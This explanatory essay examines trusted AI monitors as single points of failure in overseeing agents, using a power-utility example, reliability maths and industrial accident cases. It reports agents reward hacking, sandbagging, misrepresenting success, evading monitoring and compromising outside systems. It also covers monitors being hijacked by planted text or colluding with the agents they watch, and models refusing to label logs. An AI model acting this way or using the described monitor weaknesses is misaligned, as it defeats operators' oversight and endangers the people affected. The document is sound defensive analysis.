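# The trusted monitor as a single point of failure in the oversight of AI agents

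## What is a trusted monitor, and when is it a single point of failure?

A trusted monitor is an AI model that reviews what another AI system does and flags whatever looks suspicious. The other system is usually an agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, changing settings, and sending messages. An agent can take thousands of actions a day, more than most teams could check by hand, so the people who run it (its operators) have the monitor review them and look only at what it flags. A monitor can also be a simple program, but the hard cases need a model that can understand what the agent is doing.

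*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organizations, recommends investing in chain-of-thought monitoring but acknowledges that, like every other known method of overseeing AI, it lets some misbehavior go unnoticed. How much a miss matters depends on what other safeguards could prevent the harm. If there are none, the monitor is a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone is enough to make the whole system fail.

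### From an action to an alarm

When an agent proposes a command, ordinary software sends a copy to the monitor, along with context such as the task and the agent's recent actions. The context may also include the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The monitor returns a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, and the software compares it with a threshold the operators chose beforehand. A score above the threshold raises an alarm. The software may then hold the command until a person has reviewed it, shut the agent down, or only record the alarm in a log for someone to read the next day. Later review is soon enough for a saved draft letter, but it can't stop a command that has already opened a switch.

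A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. If a harmful command scores 62, a threshold of 60 catches it and a threshold of 70 does not, but the lower threshold also flags every harmless command that scores 65. A 5% miss rate therefore describes a monitor at one particular threshold. Staff time often determines that threshold. If a team can review only fifty alarms a day and the monitor raises five hundred, the team raises the threshold and accepts more misses.

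Both rates also depend on what the monitor can read. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, found that monitors with access to the agent's chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only its actions. The researchers judged that the leading models of the time could generally, though not perfectly, be monitored this way.

### An invented example: the power utility

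Suppose a power utility runs an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day on its control systems. Most are routine, such as reading meters, adjusting voltages or scheduling repairs, but one each day would do serious harm, for instance by cutting power to a hospital. A single monitor scores every action before it runs, and any action it flags is held until an engineer has checked it. The monitor misses 5% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones.

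Over 100 days the agent takes a million actions, and on average they fall out like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The engineers get about 101 alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 106 points to a harmful action. The monitor correctly passes 99% of harmless actions, but these are so much more common than harmful ones that nearly all the alarms are false. The monitor also misses five harmful actions over the whole period, or one every twenty days. If misses are independent, the probability of a 30-day month without one is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%.

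The utility would soon stop using an agent that attempted something harmful every day. If the agent attempted one harmful action a year instead, the same monitor would miss one every twenty years on average. The utility can therefore learn little about its risk from the miss rate alone. It also needs to know how often the agent attempts harm, which nobody knows in advance.

### Why the trusted model is often the weaker one

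A trusted model is one that its operators are confident will not work against them. The term does not imply that the model is good at its work. Operators may base their confidence on long use or extensive testing, but very often they base it on the model's limits. To deceive its operators over many actions, a model has to work out when somebody is checking, keep its story consistent and choose the right time to act. A model that cannot do these things would be bad at sustained deception even if it were inclined to try.

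Operators have no such reassurance about the most capable models, but they want to use them as agents because they do the best work. Operators therefore usually pair a strong agent with a weaker monitor. A copy of the agent would understand the agent's work better, but an operator who doubts the agent must also doubt its copy.

The drawback of this pairing is that the monitor may not understand what it reads. A long script can be harmful as a whole even when each line is harmless, and a weaker model is more likely to miss this. The difference in ability matters less because recognizing a bad action is often easier than devising one, and because a monitor can spend longer on each action. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* tested the effect of extra time by letting a weak monitor use more computing power while it read a strong agent's output. The monitor's detection improved, and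 it improved further with access to the agent's chain of thought. With that access, each added amount of computing also helped more than before. An operator can therefore make up part of the difference in ability by using more computing on every action the agent takes.

"Trusted" has an older meaning in computer security, where a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security of the whole system. Calling a monitor trusted in this sense acknowledges that the system's security depends on it.

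### Parts in series and parts in parallel

Whether one part can bring down a system depends on how the parts connect. Reliability engineers start from two basic arrangements. Parts are in series when the system needs all of them, like the links of a chain. In the series model that the US standards agency sets out in NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, the first part to fail takes the system down with it. The chance that the system works is then the product of the chances that each part works:

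R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

A US military handbook available from NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command, traces this formula to the team behind the German V-1 missile in the Second World War and says some engineers call it Lusser's law. By this formula, ten parts that each work 99% of the time make a system that works only about 90% of the time, and each part is a single point of failure.

Parts are in parallel when any one of them is enough. Such a system fails only when all of its parts have failed, as the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001) puts it, so here the chances of failure multiply:

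Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, illustrates the idea in its glossary with a skydiver who carries a main and a reserve parachute and is harmed only if both fail. If each parachute failed once in a thousand jumps (an invented figure), both would fail once in a million. What NIST calls the "r out of n" model falls between the two arrangements, because the system needs at least r of its n identical parts to work. All these calculations are valid only if the parts fail independently, which may not be true if they share a cause of failure.

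Whether monitoring is a single point of failure depends on whether the agent's own good conduct counts as a safeguard. Harm occurs only if the agent attempts something harmful and the monitoring lets it pass, so if good conduct counts, monitoring is the backup and neither is a single point of failure. But operators install a monitor because they cannot vouch for the agent's conduct. A careful operator therefore plans for the case in which the agent does attempt harm, and in that case monitoring is the only safeguard left, which makes it a single point of failure.

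What is left is a chain. The log has to record the action, the monitor has to score it above the threshold, and the engineer has to judge the alarm correctly. Suppose, at the utility, that the log records 99% of actions, the monitor flags 95% of the harmful ones and the engineers judge 99% of real alarms correctly. The chain then stops 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 93%, of the harmful actions. Every link in it is a single point of failure. The monitor deserves the most attention because it is the weakest of them: copying a command is a mechanical job that software rarely gets wrong, while deciding whether a command is suspicious takes judgment. (In what follows, the log and the engineers at the utility work perfectly, so that 5% remains the figure for misses.)

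### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a well-documented single point of failure. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software named MCAS, which used a reading of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

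False readings from that one sensor set off MCAS more than twenty times on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. The majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that a Boeing employee had asked in a December 2015 email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". Boeing kept the single sensor, even though an earlier version of MCAS, on a refueling tanker it built for the US Air Force, had used at least two.

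The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, listed the single sensor first among the safety issues in its review of the design. Boeing's new software uses both sensors, so one bad signal can no longer set off MCAS. It also allows only one activation each time the angle is high and limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that the pilots can still control the aircraft if something goes wrong. However, the new software switches MCAS off when certain sensor faults occur, so adding the second sensor also makes MCAS more likely to be unavailable. This is a good trade because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS for the rest of a flight. It would be a worse trade for a function that the aircraft could not do without.

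A faulty sensor was only part of the cause of each crash. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and that one of them, Nurcahyo Utomo, said the crash would not have happened if any of the nine had been absent. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the same Lion Air aircraft had flown with the same fault the day before and landed safely because a third pilot in the cockpit understood the problem and told the crew which switches to use. Calling a part a single point of failure therefore requires specifying the system. The sensor was a single point of failure for MCAS, but the flight as a whole had a backup, the crew, which worked on one of the three flights.

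A monitor is also in a worse position than the sensor. MCAS failed by acting on a false alarm, and the pilots could feel the nose drop. A monitor that misses a harmful action does nothing, so people may not notice the failure.

### When the monitor is safety-critical

Many single points of failure are harmless, such as the only printer in an office. A part is safety-critical when its failure could kill or injure people or do major damage. In a handbook of safety definitions, NASA (2018) similarly calls a software component critical if its behavior could lead to a catastrophic event or force the crew to abort. NASA's standard 8719.29 requires a space system to have "at least single failure tolerance to catastrophic events", which means that no one failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

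By this measure, the same monitor can be safety-critical in one job and unimportant in another. A miss means an embarrassing letter if the monitor watches an agent that drafts letters to the utility's customers, but it can leave a hospital without power if the monitor watches the agent on the control systems. A utility that adopted NASA's rule could not rely on a single monitor to oversee the control-system agent, however low its miss rate.

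### Broken, mistaken or hijacked

A monitor breaks when it delivers no verdict because its program has crashed, its data has stopped arriving, or nobody switched it on. According to *Do AI models want to be monitored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, no monitors of the models' reasoning were running during certain OpenAI evaluations, and the misbehavior was discovered only after the models had compromised outside systems. Breakdown is the easiest failure to guard against, since ordinary software can detect that a score has not arrived. The consequences depend on the rule for a missing score. Holding the action loses the utility a day's work, while letting it go ahead leaves the utility unprotected.

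A monitor errs when it reads an action and misjudges it. The 5% in the example is an error rate, which operators can estimate by running the monitor on actions they already know to be harmful. The estimate holds for actions like those in the test. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft is another example of error. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and it kept sending readings that the software had no way to check.

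A monitor is hijacked when the material it reads steers its verdicts. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it has to judge as text. The agent may have written some of that material, or somebody else may have planted it where the agent would find it. The measured miss rate of five percent doesn't apply to a hijacked monitor, because it describes what happens when nobody is choosing actions with the monitor in mind. Somebody who can steer the verdict may get every harmful action through.

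These failures would look very different to the utility's engineers. If the monitor breaks and the software lets actions through unchecked, the hundred or so daily alarms drop to zero, and somebody will probably ask why that day. If the monitor errs at its usual rate, the alarms continue and it misses one harmful action in twenty. If somebody has hijacked the monitor so that it ignores only harmful actions, the engineers still get about a hundred false alarms a day. Only the one real alarm is missing, and on most days they could not tell.

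## Why does the oversight of AI agents so often depend on one monitor?

AI developers run many agents on their own code and computers. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, a post from the evaluation group Apollo Research, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of these agents, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. Operators tend to rely on one such monitor because agents produce more text than people can read, strong monitors are expensive to run, and few models are both trusted and capable. Once a monitor produces a score, it is also convenient to connect the other safeguards to it.

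### More activity than people can read

In 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and an unsanctioned message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty working years to read them all. METR gave most of the reading to AI models. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that this cost roughly $400,000 and that METR had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR warned in its report that these models were often unreliable and might have made errors that its staff had not caught.

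The power utility has the same problem on a smaller scale. If an engineer needs three minutes to check an action, checking all 10,000 would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 engineers working eight-hour shifts. With the monitor, the engineers check only the 101 or so daily alarms, which takes one engineer about five hours. The work is dispiriting because about 100 of those alarms are false and only 0.95 a day is real on average, so an engineer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99% of the time.

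A better detection rate would hardly change this. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

With p at one in 10,000, even a monitor that missed nothing would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500.

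By the same numbers, the utility can't do without the monitor. If the engineers ignored it and spent their five hours reviewing 101 actions picked at random, they would find a harmful action about once in a hundred days. The monitor's alarms lead them to 95 in the same period. With the monitor, engineers find about 94 times as many harmful actions per minute of review, and they couldn't make up that difference by being more diligent.

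Alarms are much easier to handle when the misbehavior is common. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organization Transluce. Around 2% of them contained a severe case of the agent misrepresenting its success, and a similar share contained severe evasion of monitoring. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it could not get to work. If a monitor with the utility's error rates checked those sessions for one of these behaviors, it would raise about 163 true alarms and 84 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be real.

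Computer security teams already work under this kind of load. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of the staff in security operations centers report burnout. They add that reviewing an agent takes knowledge of its field. If a bank's agent turns down a new client, a reviewer trained only to sort alerts may not be able to tell whether the agent made a defensible judgment or discriminated.

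### A test of AI models as auditors

Hall and Thompson measured how well AI models find misbehavior in agents' logs. They started from MALT, METR's collection of logs in which leading models work through its own test tasks. In October 2025 METR had people label some of the logs for misbehavior and then tested whether AI auditors, which are monitors that read the log after the agent has finished, found the same cases. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with two of METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second set of logs showing risky behavior by agents working for real users.

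They looked for two kinds of misbehavior in the METR logs. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to get a good score, as when OpenAI's o3 model altered the code that graded its work so that it would always pass. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by deliberately doing poor work. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 detected 98% of the reward hacking and that detection of sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%.

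The sandbagging figure deserves less confidence because researchers produced most of those cases by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged unprompted might leave different traces. The reward hacking cases were closer to what an operator would encounter, because models such as o3 cheated without being told to.

Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they had to sift through. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of alarms would be real. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about that ratio if one log in thirty contained misbehavior. At the utility, where one action in 10,000 is harmful, the same monitor would raise about 500 false alarms a day, five times as many as the engineers already get.

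Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of misbehavior, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. If an auditor flags 7% of logs and its error rates are known, an analyst can calculate the true share of logs that contain misbehavior. But operators who put a monitor in front of a live agent need it to catch individual harmful commands, and they cannot correct for a missed command that cuts power to a hospital in the same way.

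### What a strong monitor costs

A monitor that reads everything an agent writes needs computing power in proportion to the amount of text. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, models that check another model's output for policy violations as it is produced, which at first added 23% to the computing power needed to run the model. At that rate, two such monitors would add 46% and three would add 69%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that his company shifted a lot of computing power to new monitoring systems and alignment research, so the demand is noticeable even for the richest developers.

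Anthropic cut the 23% overhead to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share that the check flags. To illustrate with invented figures, if the light check adds 0.5% and sends 2% of traffic to an analysis that adds 23%, the total overhead is 0.5% + 0.02 × 23%, or just under 1%.

Such a cascade also spares the people at the end of it many false alarms. Suppose the utility put a second monitor behind the first, with the same error rates, and called an engineer only when both flagged an action. If their errors were independent, false alarms would fall from 100 a day to one, and nearly half of all alarms would be real. But both monitors would flag a harmful action only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the time, so misses would rise from 5% to almost 10%. Because the later stages check only what the first stage flags, the system can't catch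 more than its first stage does, however good the later models are. Operators also have the strongest reason to make that first stage cheap.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend basing spending on risk, with heavy monitoring for an agent that runs compliance checks on loans and little for one that summarizes meetings. They find that engineering budgets currently determine how much monitoring an agent gets. An operator following their advice could afford several monitors for the few agents that can do serious damage, which is a better use of the money than one mediocre monitor for every agent.

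### Few models are both trusted and capable

An operator with the money for more monitors would still have to find models fit for the job, and few qualify because the models that are easiest to trust are often the weaker ones.

The list of possible monitors can shrink further for practical reasons. Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, but both refused to label the logs. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have persuaded them, but kept METR's wording for comparison. A developer could use a competitor's model, but it would then be sending its unreleased code and research to the competitor. The list can also shrink each time the operator upgrades the agent, because a monitor that was capable enough to follow what the old agent did may not be able to follow the new one.

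How much ability is it worth giving up for trust? Suppose the utility can choose between an older model that flags 80% of harmful actions and a newer one that flags 98%. The engineers are 99% confident that the older model would not work against them, and 90% confident of the newer one. Suppose also that a monitor working against the utility would let every harmful action through. The expected share of harmful actions caught is then

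Older model: 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 79%

Newer model: 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 88%

The newer model catches more harmful actions on average, and would do so until the engineers' confidence in it fell below about 81%. But it has a one-in-ten chance of catching none for as long as the utility uses it, while the older model almost certainly catches four in five. The average is a sensible guide when the agent drafts letters, but if the agent can cut power to a hospital, the engineers could reasonably prefer the older model despite its lower average.

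The 90% confidence may also be too high when the agent is deliberately attempting harm, which is when the utility needs the monitor most. The engineers should therefore estimate how far they would trust the monitor in that case. If the monitor is a copy of the agent, a deliberate attempt by the agent is strong evidence against the monitor too. Their confidence might then drop to 50%, and the expected catch rate to 49%, well below that of the older model. If the agent is merely careless, its copy has no reason to conceal the mistake, and the original figure can stand. The choice of monitor therefore depends on which kind of misbehavior the operator expects.

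### One score behind many safeguards

Most safeguards need something to trigger them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to prevent harm by detecting worrying behavior and then triggering automated safeguards or human review. Its companion paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says that a core approach is to have monitors block an agent's actions before they cause harm, and reports that using a language model as the monitor is now common.

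Dependence on one monitor can grow as engineers add safeguards. The utility's engineers start with a monitor that holds suspicious commands. Later they add an automatic shutdown, a call to the engineer on duty and a report to management. Each of these needs a trigger, and the monitor already produces a suspicion score, so the engineers connect all of them to it. The utility now has four safeguards that depend on the same model, and when that model misses a harmful action, none of them starts.

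OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows why a company might choose a single reviewer with its eyes open. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which ordinary software limits the files and networks an agent can reach. Any action outside the sandbox used to need the user's approval, unless the user switched to a "Full Access" mode that removed the limits altogether. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a third mode in which a separate agent reviews those actions in the user's place. They illustrate it with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

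| What happened to the action | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent and got approval | 713 |
| Got a refusal, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Got a refusal, after which Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times under manual approval, but did so only three times with the reviewing agent. This fits the overall finding of roughly 200 times fewer interruptions. By April 2026, the mode with the reviewing agent accounted for most of the tokens used in the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI.

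For the 713 approved actions, the reviewing agent's verdict was the only approval. Trębacz and colleagues say that the agent catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped", which leaves room for misses. They favor it because constant requests for approval frustrate users, who then switch to Full Access and give up oversight entirely. If that is the realistic alternative, one automated reviewer is a clear improvement, even though it becomes a single point of failure for the actions it reviews.

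The sandbox in this design applies regardless of any monitor's score. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, likewise lists sandboxing and the model's alignment alongside monitoring. Some people would rely on such limits instead of monitors. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that limits work only against failures somebody has predicted, and that monitoring is meant for the rest. The reply is fair, but it also means that the monitor may well be the only safeguard against an unforeseen failure.

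### Monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic

Earlier in 2026 OpenAI said that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with its most powerful models, at the time GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, and sent the more severe cases to people for review within 30 minutes. Under 0.1% of the traffic was unmonitored, mainly from custom or local setups. At the utility's pace of about 10,000 actions a day, up to ten actions a day would go unmonitored, and an agent would take about 208 actions in 30 minutes.

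OpenAI has since described a more elaborate system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026), with four automated layers followed by a human response. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state instead of its text. The next three layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The older figures for coverage and delay describe the earlier system and may not hold for this one.

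Whether four layers give four chances to catch an action depends on how they connect. If the probes and the reviewer each read all the traffic and either can raise an alarm, a harmful action has to get past both. If each layer examines only what the one below has flagged, the layers form a cascade, and its miss rate can't be lower than the bottom layer's. Judging by its name, an investigative agent probably starts from an existing alarm, so the upper layers are likely to help more with sorting alarms than with finding harm that the lower ones missed.

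Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a cascade of this second sort, though they look for forbidden content in a model's output, not for an agent working against its operators. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) describe how a typical developer oversees its internal agents, drawing on public materials from Anthropic and OpenAI and on recent research. This composite developer logs its agents' work and automatically flags suspicious parts. Filters then remove some of the flags, a further step summarizes the rest, and people examine a minority of cases in depth. Carlucci and colleagues caution that no particular company necessarily works exactly this way. They also identify hazards in the arrangement, including the mismatch between a 30-minute delay and the speed at which agents act.

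Human reviewers in such a pipeline depend on a model to decide which cases reach them and on another software step to summarize each case. A reviewer who sees a misleading summary may clear a harmful action that the first monitor correctly flagged.

### One very capable monitor, or several?

Developers have good reason to use the strongest model available as the monitor, since a weak monitor can't flag what it can't follow. A single monitor is also easier to test, and its team can put all their effort into finding its blind spots. OpenAI staff have defended their choice on similar grounds, adding that most of the misbehavior they see comes from models fixated on completing the task, or on appearing to. When they described the GPT-5.4 system, they had found no real case of sabotage or scheming. If an agent is only cutting corners to finish a job, a monitor that is a copy of it has no motive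 to cover for it, so the monitor's ability matters more than its independence.

Critics answered that a developer monitors its models because it does not trust them, and that a model that had begun to scheme could decline to report a copy of itself. The staff agreed that this was a concern and that they would have to watch for collusion. They also said that in practice several different monitors, including older models, check each run of an agent, and that they want to keep it that way.

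That answer partly meets the objection, but it relies on experience with earlier models, and a record of harmless motives in one generation of models is limited evidence about the next. monika_j and Hobbhahn point to multiple incidents with rogue agents during 2026, and list "The monitors are trusted" among the claims that outside evaluators should test from inside a developer. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

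A monitor can side with the agent without scheming. During its investigation, METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. Their shared origins may have contributed, but a model from another company might do the same, since a transcript presents events as the agent saw them. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models are more lenient towards others from the same company.

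Adding more of a developer's own models as monitors is not a sure remedy. Developers often make small, cheap models by distillation, which trains them on a large model's output, so they may inherit its faults as well as its skills. Older models can't be copies of the agent because they predate it, but they probably share much of its training data and many of its training methods. They also aren't always cheaper. GPT-4, for example, costs more per token than the GPT-5 models that replaced it.

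## What happens to the other safeguards when the monitor fails?

Operators who worry about relying on one monitor usually add safeguards behind it. So far the power utility's engineers have judged every alarm correctly, but suppose they wrongly approve 10% of the harmful actions they review. The utility therefore adds rollback, in which ordinary software saves the current settings when the monitor raises an alarm and restores them if an approved action causes trouble. Rollback fails 20% of the time. Engineer review and rollback both start only when the monitor raises an alarm.

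### Why multiplying the failure rates gives the wrong answer

A quick estimate of the harm that gets through multiplies the three failure rates:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%

With one harmful action a day, that would be one success in nearly three years. The estimate is wrong because an action that the monitor misses never reaches an engineer, and the software never saves the settings. All of the 5% that the monitor misses therefore gets through. Review and rollback get a chance only at the other 95%, and they both fail on 2% of it:

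0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, or 6.9%

That is 69 times the first estimate, or about one harmful action every two weeks. If m is the monitor's miss rate, h is the failure rate of human review and r is the failure rate of rollback, the share of harmful actions that get through is m + (1 − m)hr. This share can't fall below m, however small h and r become.

| Change at the utility | Harmful actions that get through |
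|---|---|
| None | 6.9% |
| Engineers wrongly approve 5% instead of 10% | 6.0% |
| Engineers and rollback never fail | 5.0% |
| Monitor misses 2.5% instead of 5% | 4.5% |
| Rollback no longer needs an alarm | 2.9% |

Halving the monitor's miss rate does more good than making both of the other safeguards perfect. The change in the last row does even more good without altering the monitor. In that row, the software saves the settings before every command and restores them whenever the utility's meters show a fault. Rollback then also covers the actions that the monitor missed, so the share that gets through is (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) × 0.20.

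As with the skydiver's two parachutes, multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently, a condition that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attaches to the formula. Advice on AI safety often recommends such layers, usually pictured as slices of Swiss cheese. In this picture, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) takes from accident research, an accident normally happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), several "independent and overlapping" layers may be advisable, much as vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce infections. A mask still filters the air if the vaccine fails, but the utility's review and rollback take effect only if the monitor has already worked.

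### Three alarms on one gauge

Engineers outside AI have made the same mistake. On the evening of December 10, 2005, petrol began flowing into a tank at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London. At 3:05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck, and the control room's screen kept showing the same level while the tank filled. The tank's three alarms for a rising level all took their readings from that gauge, so none could sound. *Buncefield*, an account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the UK regulators for major industrial hazards, explains that the staff were used to relying on alarms and that the supervisor did not notice the danger.

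Petrol began to spill at 5:37, two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, shortly after six. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

Like a monitor that gives a harmful action a low score, the gauge gave a reading that looked normal, so nobody had a reason to check it. For this purpose, the tank's three alarms amounted to one, as did the utility's four safeguards, which were connected to one suspicion score.

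The tank also had a backup, a separate switch that should have closed the valves and sounded its own alarm, but it failed too. A lever on the switch needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and the installers left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering. A backup that is needed only once in several years can be broken in between without anyone noticing. The utility's engineers would have to trigger their rollback on purpose from time to time to find such a fault in it.

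### Too many alarms

A monitor can also overload human reviewers with false alarms, even if it misses nothing. Suppose a change in the agent's work triples the utility's false alarm rate to 3%. The engineers then get about 300 alarms a day, which take 15 hours to check. One engineer on an eight-hour shift can check 160 of them, leaving almost half unread.

People may stop paying attention well before they run out of time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked their permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

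If the utility's engineers did no better than the average tester, they would wrongly approve 86% of the harmful actions they reviewed, and about 21% of all harmful actions would get through. They would probably do better, because the testers were not working on their own code and no monitor had marked the dangerous request as suspicious. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was explaining why an automated reviewer should replace these requests by default. Even so, the 10% assumed in the example looks too low.

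The experiment also gives a rough check on whether people catch what a model misses. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands and let 116 through. The testers refused only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked. If the testers and the reviewer had failed independently, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The difference is small, but it suggests that some commands were harder for both to catch.

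False alarms can also weaken the response to real ones. Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of a typical developer includes a scenario in which someone stops an agent that was working normally, and coworkers then become less willing to order or obey the next stop, even if it is justified.

### The alarm system that stopped in 2003

People can take a long time to notice a monitor outage, even though it should be easier to notice than a miss because the alarms stop. This happened before the blackout of August 14, 2003, in the northeastern United States and Canada. At 2:14 that afternoon, the alarm software stopped working at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American power grids, lists the lack of a system for detecting such a failure as a cause of the blackout in its final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*.

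The company's computer support staff learned at 2:54 that a server had failed. They restarted the system but did not fully test it, so they missed that the alarms were still not working, and they did not tell the control room. From 3:05 on, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. For more than 90 minutes, the operators did not suspect that the alarms had failed, although scores of routine alarms would normally have come in during that time. Because they trusted their screens, they discounted phone calls warning that conditions on their grid were getting worse, according to The Register (2004). The callers were a safeguard that did not depend on the alarm software, but the lack of alarms made their warnings less believable.

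By 4:06 the failures were spreading beyond northeastern Ohio, and 50 million people eventually lost power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. NERC blames the dead alarms, the overgrown trees and the regional coordinators, one of which was relying on out-of-date information, and concludes that removing any one of these causes could have prevented the blackout.

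A simple program that only counts alarms could have warned the engineers about the silence long before they became suspicious themselves. The utility in the example gets an alarm about every 14 minutes. If alarms arrive at random, the chance that any given 90-minute stretch has none is about one in 550. The program would not help against a monitor that keeps raising false alarms but skips the real ones.

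### Failing open and failing closed

Once the software detects an outage, it needs a rule for handling the agent's further actions. A system fails open if it lets actions go ahead without a verdict from the monitor, and it fails closed if it holds or refuses them.

Microsoft's content filter for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, requests still complete without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The reply carries the usual success code, so a customer's application detects the missing filtering only if its programmers have made it check for an error message inside the reply. Failing open is sensible for a chatbot whose unfiltered answers are nearly always harmless, provided that someone checks for the error.

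Claude Code, a coding agent, fails closed for most risky actions. In its automatic mode, a second model reviews these actions in place of the user. If the review server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, and it can stop altogether after ten such responses in a row, according to Anthropic. It fails open where less is at stake. If no review is available for a helper agent's finished work, the main agent still receives the helper's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

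At the utility, an hour-long monitor outage affects about 417 actions. If the system fails open, there is roughly a one in 24 chance that one of them is harmful, and nothing will stop it because review and rollback both need an alarm to start. On a normal day, an expected 0.069 harmful actions get through, so one hour without the monitor adds about 60% of a normal day's risk. If the monitor is down 1% of the time, the share of harmful actions that get through rises from 6.9% to 7.8%. This modest increase assumes that outages and harmful actions coincide only by chance. If somebody could time harmful actions to coincide with outages, all of those actions would get through.

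If the system fails closed, the 417 actions wait. Nearly all of them are harmless, and some may be urgent, such as a command that would restore a hospital's power. The utility would do better to set a separate rule for each type of action. Meter readings can go ahead without a verdict, while a command that opens a switch waits for an engineer.

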